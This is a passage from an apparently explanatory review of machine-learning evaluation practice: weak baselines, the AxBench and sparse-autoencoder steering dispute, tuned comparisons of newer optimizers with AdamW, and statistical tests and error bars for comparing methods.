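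In one of the seven papers, the researchers reported the best settings for their own network but not how they tuned the baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues took one of the paper's three datasets, which contains product reviews, and tried recommending the most popular items to everybody. They hid one item from each user's history and checked how often it appeared among the top five recommendations. The popularity list succeeded 54% of the time and the network 42%. The network did beat the simple personalized methods on this dataset, so its weakness showed only against the popularity list, which the original comparison had not included.

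Both the baselines and the networks had been tuned for the same datasets. The baselines got a fresh search, while the networks kept the published settings that their inventors had chosen for those datasets. The 11 papers that nobody could reproduce are a bigger limitation than this difference in tuning, since their methods may have been better or worse than the rest. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a longer study, covered a larger group of papers and similarly found that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 reproducible networks.

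*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) similarly found that years of claimed advances in metric learning, in which a network learns to place similar images close together, were marginal when methods were compared under equal conditions. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid motion. The main promise of these methods is speed, so they should be compared with a good conventional solver. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had compared against a weak one.

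A weak baseline leaves a claim unsupported but does not make it false, and some of the 60 methods might also beat a strong solver. McGreivy and Hakim's percentage does not describe all research on the subject, because they counted only articles that claimed a win. Researchers are generally more likely to re-examine a field when they already suspect a problem, so the failure rates in these studies cannot be applied to machine learning as a whole.

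### A re-evaluation with a weak competitor of its own

People who re-evaluate a method can also under-tune it, as a recent dispute about language models illustrates. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers hoped to steer models with these features, for example by turning one up so that the model brings that feature's concept into whatever it writes.

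Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) noted in *AxBench* that earlier steering benchmarks had covered only a few methods at a small scale. Their benchmark included the obvious alternative, which is to ask the model in the prompt to mention the concept. They used 500 concepts for each of four places inside two language models. Another language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. A harmonic mean combined the ratings, so a low rating on any of them pulled down the overall score.

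Prompting beat every other method, and fine-tuning (further training of the model) came next. Wu and colleagues also tested how well methods detect a concept in text. One of the best methods simply averages the model's internal activity over texts with the concept and subtracts the average over texts without it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The two methods are not quite comparable, because the subtraction method needs labeled examples and a sparse autoencoder learns its features without any. But Wu and colleagues used only 144 examples per concept, which a language model could write for less than a cent in total.

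Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this evaluation underestimated sparse autoencoders. They say Wu and colleagues used a single steering strength for all features, although different features may need different strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength separately for each feature and used labeled posts from question-and-answer websites to identify the concept each feature corresponds to. With these changes, sparse autoencoders scored close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method, on the AxBench scale, but still below prompting.

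Tuning explains only part of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered out features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels. Their result therefore applies to concepts that the autoencoder happens to represent well, and someone who wants to steer toward a particular concept can't count on a good match. Together, the two studies support a narrower conclusion than either title suggests: *AxBench* understated what sparse autoencoders can do in favorable cases, but prompting remains the better way to steer.

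### How common weak baselines are

A leaderboard from November 2026 provides more comprehensive evidence for one field, graph machine learning, which deals with data in the form of networks, such as molecules or papers that cite one another. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from the tables of 885 peer-reviewed papers. These results made it possible to check, for each baseline in a paper, whether another paper had already published a better score for the same method on the same dataset.

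In 67.1% of the papers Ritzert analyzed, at least one baseline was significantly below a value that was available when the paper came out. To measure how much this matters, Ritzert calculated how far the better value would move the baseline toward the best score by any method on that dataset:

$$\frac{|\text{score in the paper} - \text{best published score for that method}|}{|\text{score in the paper} - \text{best score by any method}|}.$$

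If a paper reports 70% for a baseline, another paper had already reported 76% for the same method, and the record is 80%, the ratio is 6/10, because the better result closes 6 of the 10 points between the reported baseline and the record. The ratio was at least one half in 38.5% of cases, so using the better published result would often have cut the gap between a baseline and the leading method by at least half.

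The 67.1% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. A paper with many baselines on many datasets has many chances to include a weak one, and Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons. The share of individual results with a better value elsewhere was much lower, at most 29.6% on any dataset. The best published value for a popular method is the best of many tries by many research groups, so part of its lead may be luck. The leaderboard may also sometimes combine results from incompatible tests. The rate was lower on a family of datasets that already had a maintained leaderboard, where researchers could easily look up good scores. This suggests that part of the problem is a lack of information.

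Ritzert also checked a nearly trivial baseline, a network that ignores the links in the graph and uses only each item's own data. In 57.3% of the papers that used a small dataset called Cornell, every graph-based result was lower than the best known result for such a network. A table that compares only graph methods on Cornell is therefore little evidence of whether using the graph helps.

### Automatic baselines and the strength ratio

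Reviewers rarely have time to build a strong baseline. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could build one. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers that had introduced deep learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Claude Opus 5 received the data for each task and wrote a program to solve it. The program had to run within 30 minutes on ordinary processors and could not use pretrained models.

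To compare tasks with different metrics, Ellington and colleagues defined the strength of a simple baseline as

$$\text{strength} = \frac{M_{\text{simple}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{deep}} - M_{\text{trivial}}},$$

where $M_{\text{simple}}$ is the score of the automatic baseline, $M_{\text{deep}}$ is the published score of the deep learning method, and $M_{\text{trivial}}$ is the score of a rule that learns next to nothing, such as always guessing the most common class. (The statistician David Hand had earlier used a similar ratio for older classifiers.) If the trivial rule gets 60%, the deep method 90% and the simple baseline 87%, the strength is 27/30, or 90%. The simple baseline then achieves nine tenths of everything the deep method gained over guessing.

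The automatic baseline's median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and its mean was 85.7%. It matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. On six tasks its strength was below 50%, so the deep methods' advantage there may well be real, although the language model also failed to produce a usable answer in some of its attempts at each of these six tasks.

Some of these baselines were arguably not simple. Of the 157 programs that produced a valid score, 85 used decision-tree methods, but 47 used a neural network library. The language model could also often read the published score in the task description, which gave it a target to aim for, and it may have seen the original papers during training. Ellington and colleagues compared against published scores and did not rerun the deep learning methods, so differences in data preparation could have helped either side. The ratio also depends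 on the trivial rule's score. In the example above, a trivial rule that got 80% would lower the strength from 90% to 70%, even if the two scores being compared stayed the same.

These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they matter less for the practical use that Ellington and colleagues have in mind, in which an author or reviewer asks for a quick baseline before believing a claim. If a program that ran in half an hour matches the new method on the same test, the new method's inventors should explain why, whether or not the program is simple.

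### Whether tuning can be equal

Tuning both sides equally may be difficult, though all this criticism seems to assume that researchers could have done it. Leech and colleagues say researchers must tune baselines and their own method by a "similar amount," but add that "operationalising this is fraught." Dodge and colleagues likewise write that there may be "no simple way" to make a comparison fair.

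Giving each method the same number of tries may not tune them equally well, because methods differ in how many settings they have. If a researcher considers five values for each setting, 50 tries can cover all 25 combinations for a method with two settings, but only 0.3% of the 15,625 combinations for a method with six. A researcher could also give a baseline as many tries as the new method and still handicap the baseline by searching the wrong range of values.

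Giving each method equal computing time is no more neutral than giving each the same number of tries. In the sentence-sorting experiment by Dodge and colleagues, one run of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, and one run of the convolutional network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor. With equal time, logistic regression would get 25 tries for each one the network gets. Neither rule accounts for human effort before the experiment, such as the years people have spent finding out which settings of a popular old method are worth trying.

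A method that is hard to tune arguably should not get extra tries to make up for it. Lucic and colleagues acknowledged that their rule of 100 tries per variant favored variants with fewer settings, but they considered this fair because it matches users' experience. A method that works well on the first try is better for most users than one that needs a specialist and a thousand runs. Melis and colleagues similarly wanted papers to identify methods that add many new settings or work only within narrow ranges of settings.

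Whether easy tuning should count depends on the claim. It is an advantage for the hospital in the earlier example, which retrains every month at default settings. It matters much less to a company that will spend heavily to tune a model once and then run it for millions of users. For a scientist who wants to know whether a new idea explains an improvement, ease of tuning is a separate property that can obscure the answer.

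The objection rules out a single comparison that everyone must accept as fair, but some comparisons are still less arbitrary than others. Researchers can plot each method's expected best score against the number of tries and again against computing time. If one method leads at every budget on both plots, nobody has to decide which budget is fair, though the choice of search ranges still matters. If the curves cross, researchers have to state which budget their claim applies to, as when logistic regression leads below 10 tries and the convolutional network leads above that. Comparing a heavily tuned new method with a baseline at its default settings, or with a number from an old paper, is unfair under any of these definitions.

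Equal tuning effort is hard to define, and this can also put new methods at a disadvantage. Lucic and colleagues note that the research community had already tuned several popular models, so comparing methods at their recommended settings might be unfair to the other models. A new method may need more tries than an established one to reach the same starting point, because nobody yet knows which settings work well for it.

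## A case with a measurable answer, whether newer optimizers beat AdamW

Researchers who invent an optimizer for language models usually report how much less training a model needs with it to reach the same quality. That makes their claims easier to check than most, and several groups have rerun the comparisons after carefully tuning both optimizers.

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. As Ranganath explains in *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters using gradients or statistics derived from them. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. The training program estimates the gradient from a batch of text, the optimizer adjusts the parameters, and the process repeats with the next batch.

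The simplest optimizer subtracts the gradient times the learning rate $\eta$ from the parameters. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter $w$, one of recent gradients ($m_t$) and one of their squares ($v_t$). Leaving out a correction for the first steps, its rule is

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division gives parameters with large gradients and parameters with small ones steps of similar size. The factor $(1 - \eta\lambda)$, called weight decay, shrinks every parameter a little at each step.

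Ranganath says AdamW is the default baseline because it is robust across transformers, the networks behind most language models. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, adds that it is also the default because it behaves predictably, is easy to spread across many processors, and has years of published recipes from which people can take starting settings.

AdamW treats each parameter separately, although most of a language model's parameters are entries in large matrices. Matrix-based optimizers such as Shampoo, SOAP, Kron and Muon use that structure. Muon computes approximately $UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of the matrix of averaged gradients, and uses it to update the parameters. Dropping $\Sigma$ makes the update equally strong in all the directions that the gradients contain, so a few directions with large singular values no longer dominate.

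### What a speedup measures

The speedup of a new optimizer over AdamW is

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{resource AdamW needs to reach a target}}{\text{resource the new optimizer needs to reach it}}.$$

A speedup of 2 means that an optimizer needs half as much of a resource. Xu lists five resources that people may want to save: tokens, gradient evaluations, arithmetic operations, time and memory. If a matrix-based optimizer needs 20% fewer tokens but each step takes 5% longer, its speedup is $1/0.8 = 1.25$ in tokens and $1/(0.8 \times 1.05) = 1.19$ in time.

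Small differences in loss become large differences in computation. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, show this with a standard approximation in which the loss $L$ falls as a power of the computation $C$, so that $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$. Small relative changes then obey

$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{dL}{L}.$$

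Estimates of $\alpha$ for language models go as low as 0.05, and at that value a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in computation. A slightly wrong learning rate for AdamW can therefore make a competing optimizer look much faster than it is.

The stopping point also matters, because researchers usually lower the learning rate toward zero over the last part of a run, and optimizers differ in how much they gain from this. A checkpoint saved halfway through a long run is therefore not equivalent to the end of a run half as long, which has already had its low-learning-rate phase. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, proposed Hyperball, an addition to existing optimizers that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. In their experiments, Hyperball started slightly behind ordinary weight decay and overtook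 it as the learning rate fell, so an early comparison would have favored weight decay. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) also describes Hyperball's progress as slow at first and then fast.

### Claims of 2 and measurements of 1.4

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026), the first study of that name, tested published claims that newer optimizers are faster than AdamW. It listed ten optimizers, with claimed speedups of 2 times for eight of them, 3 times for one and 1.4 times for SOAP. Several of the papers making these claims had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, for a model with 100 million parameters, AdamW became up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the speedups claimed for the new optimizers.

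They then compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The training data ranged from 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla amount, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid of values, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change lowered the loss by that much. They did this for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they searched only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. Searching would have taken too much compute for the 1.2-billion-parameter models, so they fitted a formula to the best values from the smaller models and used its predictions.

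Wen and colleagues calculated each speedup by fitting a curve to AdamW's final losses at each model size, using it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's loss, and dividing that by the number of tokens the new optimizer had used. No speedup exceeded 1.4. The matrix-based optimizers reached about 1.3 on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size NAdamW, which differs from AdamW only in a small change to how it averages gradients, did about as well as Muon and SOAP. None of the three improved average scores on a set of standard language tests. After the longest training, AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%. The paper that introduced SOAP had tuned its baseline separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

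Some earlier papers tried to make the comparison fair by giving every optimizer the same learning rate and weight decay, but the same value can have quite different effects in two update rules. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, so a shared value of 0.1 puts Lion at a disadvantage. In one of their comparisons, doubling SOAP's learning rate eliminated its lead over another optimizer, MARS.

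Even a tuned baseline can be misleading if the training setup has another flaw. The inventors of Sophia, one of the optimizers claimed to be twice as fast as AdamW, had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly. But their software did not fully shuffle the training data, and according to Wen and colleagues this made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With shuffled data, Sophia had no significant speedup on models below half a billion parameters.

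### Rankings that change with batch size

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) reported a similar comparison at about the same time, with a different ranking. AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW, was the best overall. Pagliardini is one of its inventors. Basic Muon did poorly with small batches, though a version with weight decay on all matrices did well throughout.

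Wen and colleagues think most of the disagreement comes from batch size. The most thoroughly tuned experiments by Semenov and colleagues used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while those by Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradient estimates, so optimizers that average over more past gradients have an advantage, which shrinks as batches grow. The choice of batch size may have depended on hardware. Wen and colleagues had 128 processors, which only large batches could use fully, while Semenov and colleagues apparently had between one and eight larger processors. The two groups also tuned differently on bigger models, so batch size may not explain all of the disagreement.

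*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) later isolated the effect of batch size by training a small language model on about 1.7 billion tokens with five optimizers, retuning each one at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million it was third, with a loss 0.021 higher than that of Shampoo, which came first. Muon's loss was 0.0035 lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens and 0.0037 higher at 2 million. SOAP's fall is stronger evidence that the ranking depends on batch size, because the gaps between Muon and Shampoo are barely above the 0.003 that Wen and colleagues had required before accepting a new setting.

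Dang and colleagues also proved that such reversals can happen when every optimizer has its best possible settings. Their proof compares plain gradient descent with Newton's method, which divides each gradient by the curvature $h$ of the loss in that direction. Let $w$ be the distance from the optimum in one direction, $B$ the batch size, $c$ the variance of the gradient noise from a single example, and $z_t$ a random draw. The two rules are

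$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,w_t - \eta\sqrt{c/B}\;z_t \quad \text{(gradient descent)},$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,w_t - \frac{\eta}{h}\sqrt{c/B}\;z_t \quad \text{(Newton)}.$$

In a flat direction with $h = 0.01$, each step of Newton's method removes 100 times as large a share of the remaining distance, but it also adds 100 times as much noise. Larger batches reduce the noise and leave fewer steps for the same amount of data, so fast progress per step matters more. Matrix-based optimizers involve a similar trade-off, though the proof does not cover them directly.

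Training length can also change which optimizer performs best. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best matrix-based optimizer at 1 to 4 times the Chinchilla amount of data, but SOAP and Kron outperformed it at 8 times. SOAP also beat Muon when they trained a 300-million-parameter model on 16 times the Chinchilla amount.

### A contest with fixed rules

These studies all count tokens and tune each optimizer for its task. The AlgoPerf benchmark measures time on fixed hardware, and each entry in its self-tuning track must use the same configuration, except for batch size, on nine workloads ranging from translation to MRI reconstruction. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results for 13 entries, using the scoring rule described earlier, which compares each entry's time with the fastest on that workload.

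Schedule-Free AdamW, a variant that averages the parameters instead of decaying the learning rate on a planned schedule, came first. The second-place entry was labeled AdEMAMix but was effectively AdamW. Its slow average was set to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000, so the feature that distinguishes AdEMAMix had almost no effect. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth. The better of two Muon entries came sixth. The table shows how long this entry and the second-place one took to reach each target, as a share of the time allowed.

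| Workload | AdamW | Muon | Muon's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on advertisements | 0.59 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| Language modeling | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Translation | 0.72 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.37 | 0.11 | 3.4 |
| MRI reconstruction | 0.37 | not reached | – |
| Speech recognition, first model | 0.75 | not reached | – |

Neither entry reached the target on the other three workloads. Muon was faster on every workload where both succeeded, including language modeling, but it scored 0.42 overall against the other entry's 0.52, because a missed target scores zero however close the entry came. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, Muon rose from sixth place to first. However, the effect of easing targets by the same percentage varies by workload. A 10% easier target cut the time an older baseline needed to about 5% of the original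 on the advertising workload, but only to about 75% on language modeling.

The ban on tuning for each workload also hurts Muon. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings per optimizer on all nine workloads. They scored each run by dividing the time allowed by the time to the target, which they extrapolated for some unfinished runs. Muon beat NAdamW by an average of 1.97 to 1.51 when each workload used the optimizer's best setting for it, but trailed slightly, 0.93 to 0.99, when all nine used the optimizer's best single setting.

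### From small models to large ones

Nobody can tune eleven optimizers on a model that costs many millions of dollars to train, so the choice for such a model rests largely on experiments with smaller ones. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, analyze what this inference assumes. They write the effect of a change $a$, such as switching optimizers, on an outcome $y$, such as the final loss, as

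$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi],$$

where $\psi$ is the rest of the training recipe, including the model's size, and $\emptyset$ means no change. With small models, researchers can afford enough controlled runs to estimate $\tau$ reliably and to show that the change caused it. But they estimate it for a small recipe $\psi'$, and they want to know it for the large recipe $\psi$. More small experiments cannot show that the two effects agree. Only runs at a larger scale can.

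König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, as well as several cases in which predictions failed once the training data or other parts of the training setup changed. Comparing optimizers is harder than predicting one model's loss, because the difference between the two losses is small and a modest error in either prediction can change which optimizer appears better.

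The fall in speedup from 1.4 to 1.1 in the first *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* study suggests that the advantage of matrix-based optimizers might vanish in large models. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to the losses from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that the larger models had the wrong hyperparameters. They derived rules for how each optimizer's learning rate should change with the network's width and depth, and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a speedup of about 1.4 over a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas the speedup quickly disappeared without them as the models grew. Wen and colleagues had used a full search at 1.2 billion parameters to check their formula for predicting hyperparameters, but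 only for AdamW. If the formula's settings for Muon were wrong, that could also make its speedup appear to shrink with scale.

The Hyperball study supports part of each position. Ordinary Muon again gained only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters, but Muon with Hyperball gained 20–30%, and the gain grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters its loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) report that their own matrix-based optimizer is 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW, with no sign that the speedup declines in models that use up to 8 billion parameters per token. They tuned AdamW directly where they could. Both results come from researchers testing their own methods, but the gains they claim are far smaller than those claimed earlier.

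In the largest comparison, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion active for each token, on at least 1 trillion tokens. Their standard batch was 25 million tokens and their largest was 100 million. AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP held up much better. In the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with double the standard batch finished with a lower loss than AdamW with the standard batch. But only the Muon run started with small batches and built up, so the optimizer may not explain the whole difference. The finished Muon model scored higher than the AdamW model in coding (63.5% against 59.0%) and lower in mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%).

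Khona and colleagues transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the typical size of the updates, rather than tuning each optimizer separately. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect for Muon. A better rule might widen Muon's lead or, if AdamW's own settings were poor, narrow it.

None of these studies found an optimizer that trains language models twice as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. But matrix-based optimizers beat it in nearly all of them, usually by 10% to 40%, which saves a lot of money on an expensive run. The larger runs so far have not supported the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, although they used different architectures and batch sizes and so did not test it directly. When researchers move from small models to large ones, they carry over both an optimizer and a rule for choosing its settings, and they can easily mistake a failure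 of the rule for a failure of the optimizer.

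## Differences that chance can produce

Even after fair tuning, one method can beat another by luck. In the optimizer studies, for example, Muon and Shampoo switched ranks, with differences in loss of less than 0.004. Whether such a gap would appear again if the experiment were repeated depends on its size and on what changes in the repetition.

### What can vary

Dietterich names four sources of chance variation in a comparison: which examples are in the test set, which are in the training set, random choices inside the learning algorithm, and wrong labels. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) add the hyperparameter search, which can produce different settings each time someone runs it.

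Bouthillier and colleagues measured each of these sources separately on five tasks, including image classification and language tasks. For most sources, they trained 200 models per task, changing only that source between runs. For the hyperparameter search, they ran each of several search methods 20 times. Redrawing the training and test data caused the most variation, about as much as the limited size of the test set would produce by itself. The network's random starting values generally caused less than half as much variance, and the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting values. Researchers who only reran a method with new starting values, the usual precaution at the time, therefore missed the largest source.

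If a researcher trains one model with each of two methods and calculates an error bar from the test examples, the error bar covers only the variation due to the choice of test examples. It leaves out variation due to the training data, the seed and the hyperparameter search, so it applies to the two trained models, not to the methods.

### The standard error of a score

The standard error of an accuracy is roughly how far the measured value typically falls from the value that an unlimited supply of similar test examples would give. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent examples, it is

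$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A model that gets 30% on a test of 30 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/30} = 0.084$, or 8.4 percentage points. A model that gets 90% on 10,000 images has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/10{,}000} = 0.003$, or 0.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so it is roughly 14% to 46% for the first model and 89.4% to 90.6% for the second. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

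Many tests of language models violate the assumption of independence because they ask several questions about the same text. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. When Miller (2024) accounted for this grouping in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

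Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Asking each question several times reduces this error, but not the error from having few questions. In one of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions and each model answers each question once. The smallest gap between two models that this test would detect 80% of the time is about 13 points. With ten answers per question, it falls to under 8.

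Miller also calculates that, under plausible assumptions and with no randomness in the answers, a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm. By the same calculation, the smallest gap that a 30-question test can detect is 17 points.

### Two models on the same examples

Researchers usually test both models on the same examples, and this can make the difference between them more certain than their separate error bars suggest. The standard error of the difference is

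$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual examples. Models tend to find the same examples hard, so $\rho$ is usually positive. If the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 makes the standard error of the difference 29% smaller than it would be on separate tests.

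On the 1999 MNIST leaderboard, the boosted LeNet-4 made about 70 mistakes on 10,000 images and the best LeNet-5 about 80. If their mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 0.12 points, which is more than the gap of 0.10 points. But the two networks probably shared many mistakes. Here are two invented patterns that would both produce these error rates:

| | First pattern | Second pattern |
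|---|---|---|
| Both networks right | 9,900 | 9,920 |
| Only LeNet-4 right | 30 | 10 |
| Only LeNet-5 right | 20 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 70 |
| Standard error of the difference (points) | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Only the images on which the networks disagree are evidence about which is better. McNemar's test, which Dietterich recommends when researchers can train each method only once, in effect treats every disagreement as a coin toss. In 50 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 comes up about 20% of the time, so the first pattern is weak evidence for LeNet-4. Ten tosses all land on the same side only 0.2% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the second. Readers who know only the two accuracies can't tell these cases apart. Miller therefore asks researchers to publish the difference with its standard error, along with the correlation.

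### Tests for comparing methods

Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, conventionally less than 5% of the time. The main tests differ in their assumptions and in what researchers have to repeat.

| Test | Procedure | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar | Train each method once; count the test examples that only one model gets right | Training data and seeds matter little |
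| t test on repeated splits | Divide one dataset at random many times; train and test both methods each time | The differences are independent and normally distributed |
| 5×2 cross-validation | Halve one dataset five times; train on each half and test on the other | Results from different halves are nearly independent; the comparison would come out the same with twice the training data |
| Wilcoxon | Rank the differences between two methods on many datasets by size | Datasets are independent; larger differences count for more, whatever the dataset |
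| Friedman | Rank several methods on each dataset; compare average ranks | Datasets are independent |
| Probability of outperforming | Train both methods many times; count how often A wins | The repetitions vary everything relevant |

In 1998 the t test on repeated splits of a dataset was the most popular significance test for comparing machine learning methods, according to Dietterich. All the splits reuse the same examples, so if the dataset happens to favor one method, every split repeats that advantage, and adding splits makes it look more certain. In simulations with two equally accurate algorithms, the test found a difference much more often than the intended 5% of the time, and the rate rose with the number of splits, so Dietterich concluded that nobody should use it.

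The 5×2 test avoids this by using only one of its ten differences as the estimate and all ten to judge the noise:

$$\tilde{t} = \frac{d_1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} s_i^2}},$$

where $d_1$ is the first difference in error and $s_i^2$ measures how much the two differences from the $i$-th halving vary. The result is significant if $\tilde{t}$ is above 2.57 or below −2.57. Some of the independence assumptions behind this formula are false, as Dietterich acknowledged, and the case for the test rests on its low rate of false alarms in experiments. It also misses a lot. On one task with little data, neither it nor McNemar's test detected a difference of 10 percentage points more than about a third of the time.

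These three tests concern a single dataset. For claims across datasets, Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Wilcoxon and Friedman tests. One example compares C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, with and without a tuned setting on 14 datasets. The differences are ranked from 1 for the smallest to 14 for the largest. The ranks add up to 93 for the datasets on which the tuned version won and 12 for the others, with ties divided equally. The difference is significant because the smaller sum is below 21, the limit for 14 datasets.

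A Friedman test on four versions of C4.5 likewise found a significant difference somewhere among them. To identify which versions differ, researchers then check whether any two average ranks are further apart than

$$\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of datasets, and $q$ comes from a table. For comparing every pair, the critical difference was 1.25, and the largest actual gap was 1.18. The versions were therefore not all equal, but the data could not show which ones differed. If the researchers had planned from the start to compare each tuned version only with the untuned one, the critical difference would have been 1.17, and the best tuned version would have passed. Making fewer comparisons allows a lower threshold because each extra one is another chance of a false alarm. Testing all 21 pairs among seven equally good methods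 at the 5% level produces about one false alarm on average.

The sample size in these two tests is the number of datasets, however many examples each contains. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine learning papers often use only three to five, which is too few. If two methods are equally good, one or the other will still win on all five datasets by chance in 2 cases out of 32, or 6% of the time. So even winning on all five is not significant at the 5% level.

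### How often A beats B

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a different measure, the probability that method A beats method B when both are trained again. Researchers estimate it by training both methods repeatedly, with new data splits and seeds, and calculating the share of paired runs that A wins, with a confidence interval. Under their rule, A counts as better if the whole interval lies above 0.5, which makes the result significant, and its upper end exceeds 0.75, which makes it "meaningful." If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a probability of 0.75 means that their average scores differ by about one standard deviation.

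In simulations based on the five tasks, comparing single runs gave a false alarm about 10% of the time when A was no better, and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. A stricter practice, which required the averages of 50 runs to differ by at least as much as a typical published improvement, missed about 90%. The proposed rule gave false alarms about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

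The threshold of 0.75 is a convention. Bouthillier and colleagues chose it because it separated noise from published improvements on their tasks, and they leave the final value to the research community. The rule is also lenient, since an interval from 0.55 to 0.78 passes even though A may win only 55% of the time.

Ideally, each repetition would include a new hyperparameter search, but few researchers can afford that. If all $k$ runs share the settings from one search, or the same training data, their scores are correlated, and the variance of their average is

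$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score and $\rho$ is now the correlation between runs. More runs shrink the first term but not the second. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand runs are no more precise than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found much the same in practice. When they varied only the starting values, many runs were worth at most about two independent ones. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search made them worth between 2 and 100, depending on the task, and 100 such runs took 21 hours instead of the 1,070 needed with a new search each time.

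### The reinforcement learning studies

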